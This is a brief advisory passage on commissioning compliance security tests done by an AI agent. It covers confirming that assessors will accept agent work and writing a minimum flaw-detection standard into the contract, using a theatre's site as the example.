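Before ordering a test for compliance, a customer should ask whoever will rely on the report, such as its card assessor or supervisor, whether they will accept an agent's work. Even an APAS certificate won't oblige them to accept it. A customer that also wants a minimum standard of detection should put it in the contract. The theatre might require the agent to find at least eight of ten known flaws, including every critical one, in a private copy of its site before the vendor can start the paid test.
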